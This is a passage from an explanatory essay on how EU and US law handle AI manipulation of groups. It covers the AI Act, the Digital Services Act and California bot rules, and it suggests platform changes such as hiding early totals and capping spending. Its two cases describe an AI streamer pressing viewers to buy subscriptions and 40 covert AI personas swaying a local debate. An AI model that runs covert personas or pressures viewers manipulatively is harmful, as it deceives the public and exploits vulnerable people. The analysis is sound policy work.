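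For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues suggest excluding noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. The observatory and the audited figures seem the safest places to start, because a mistake in either would not silence anyone.

### The law in Europe and the United States

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some AI manipulation of "a person or a group of persons". The ban applies only if all of these are true:

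- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition requires a comparison with what the group would have done anyway. A group experiment can provide that comparison, but a regulator looking at a single real crowd usually can't run one.

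Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. As Tsirtsis and colleagues explain, the separate duty to label AI-generated text for readers covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply to text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility.

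The dates below include changes to the AI Act that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, in full | 17 February 2024 |
| AI Act: ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: disclosure duties | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: marks on content from systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
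| AI Act: duties for systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

Developers of general-purpose models can use the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the Act, although the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess for their most capable models. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

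The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate, and to consider how fake or automated use of their service contributes. These platforms must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that this law or the AI Act would prevent the biases they found in AI-edited posts, and question how effectively the EU can enforce its rules in the current political climate.

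American law is more fragmented. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's governance framework describes such risks as involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and most influence campaigns fall far below that threshold. The EU's code is therefore more likely the reason both companies' compliance documents cover manipulation.

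Another California law, in force since 2019, bars people from using a bot to mislead others about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. It applies only if they also intend to deceive people about the content of the message. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and a 2024 rule bans fake reviews and the sale of fake followers or views for commercial purposes. Political speech has much stronger constitutional protection. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes a March 2026 letter to technology companies in which Senator Mark Warner could only recommend measures against deceptive election content.

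### Two cases

An AI streamer like Neuro-sama openly identifies itself as an AI and urges viewers to buy subscriptions before a clock runs out. It already meets the disclosure duties in the AI Act and the California bot law, but those duties don't address the pressure viewers feel from other viewers.

The EU ban on manipulation probably doesn't apply either. An emotional request for money is ordinary persuasion, and a $4.99 subscription is not significant harm. The ban would be more likely to apply if the AI lied about the deadline, invented donors or kept pressing a viewer despite having evidence that they were in debt. A separate part of Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation, and EU consumer law bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy. The AI Act doesn't make clear whether small losses spread across thousands of viewers add up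 to significant harm.

The 40 covert personas in the debate about closing the high street use deception to influence a group, so they fit the opening words of Article 5 much better than the streamer does. But a regulator would have to prove that the personas changed residents' decisions and that significant harm was likely. Everything the personas said about pollution might be true, and residents may have changed their minds for other reasons.

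The disclosure duties are easier to apply because a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone changed their mind. But someone running a secret network is unlikely to label it, and the marks on AI-generated text can disappear when an operator uses an open model or rewords the text. A system built to influence a town vote would count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the resulting duties don't begin until December 2027.

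The Digital Services Act puts the duty on the platform, which can see the accounts' activity and doesn't have to wait for proof of harm. However, its strongest rules don't apply to a small local forum, where 40 personas would distort apparent support the most. In California, the bot law might not apply if the council decided without a public vote, or if the personas lied only about who they were. The federal rule on fake reviews would not apply, because the personas aren't selling anything.

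The law therefore gives regulators few tools against the streamer, and they can use it against the covert network only after finding the operator. A ban on secretly controlling several accounts in a public debate would be easier to enforce than a ban on harmful manipulation, because a regulator could prove the control without measuring its effect. But it would need exceptions for people who keep separate accounts for their own safety.

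### Changing how platforms show and collect support

Platforms can also weaken social effects without identifying AIs, for instance by hiding early totals. In the café example, if the first 20 customers couldn't see one another's choices and everyone after them saw the totals, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 20% to about 5%. With two stooges among those 20, it would be about 13%, whereas two stooges at the front of the original queue made a wrong cascade certain.

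Hiding totals can also hold back good causes. People who would report a dangerous employer only after ten colleagues had done so need to see the count. A charity would lose the extra donations that tend to arrive as an appeal nears its target. A platform could limit this harm by hiding totals only for the first few hours or the first 100 responses, and by applying this rule to ratings and opinion polls but not to fundraising.

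Spending limits suit live streams better. A daily limit of $100 would allow about 20 basic subscriptions, enough for nearly anyone who wants to take part, but would stop one excited viewer from buying 100. It would not reduce the pressure on everyone else to spend up to the limit. Charity streams could lose their largest donors, so a platform might exempt registered charities or let viewers set their own limits in advance. Voluntary limits would interfere less, but the viewers most at risk might not set them.

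A pause would give people time to decide away from the crowd. For example, a platform could hold large gifts for an hour and let the buyer cancel, but count them towards the current target immediately so that a short deadline didn't rush anyone. Gifts that were later cancelled would then have counted too, and false pledges could make support look larger than it was. Showing pending gifts separately would reduce this problem but make the final push towards the target less exciting.

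On a forum, the equivalent would be to wait a week before counting likes from new accounts. This would slow an operator who had just created 40 personas, but not one who had prepared them months earlier. It would also delay counting likes from people who had joined because their street had flooded that morning.
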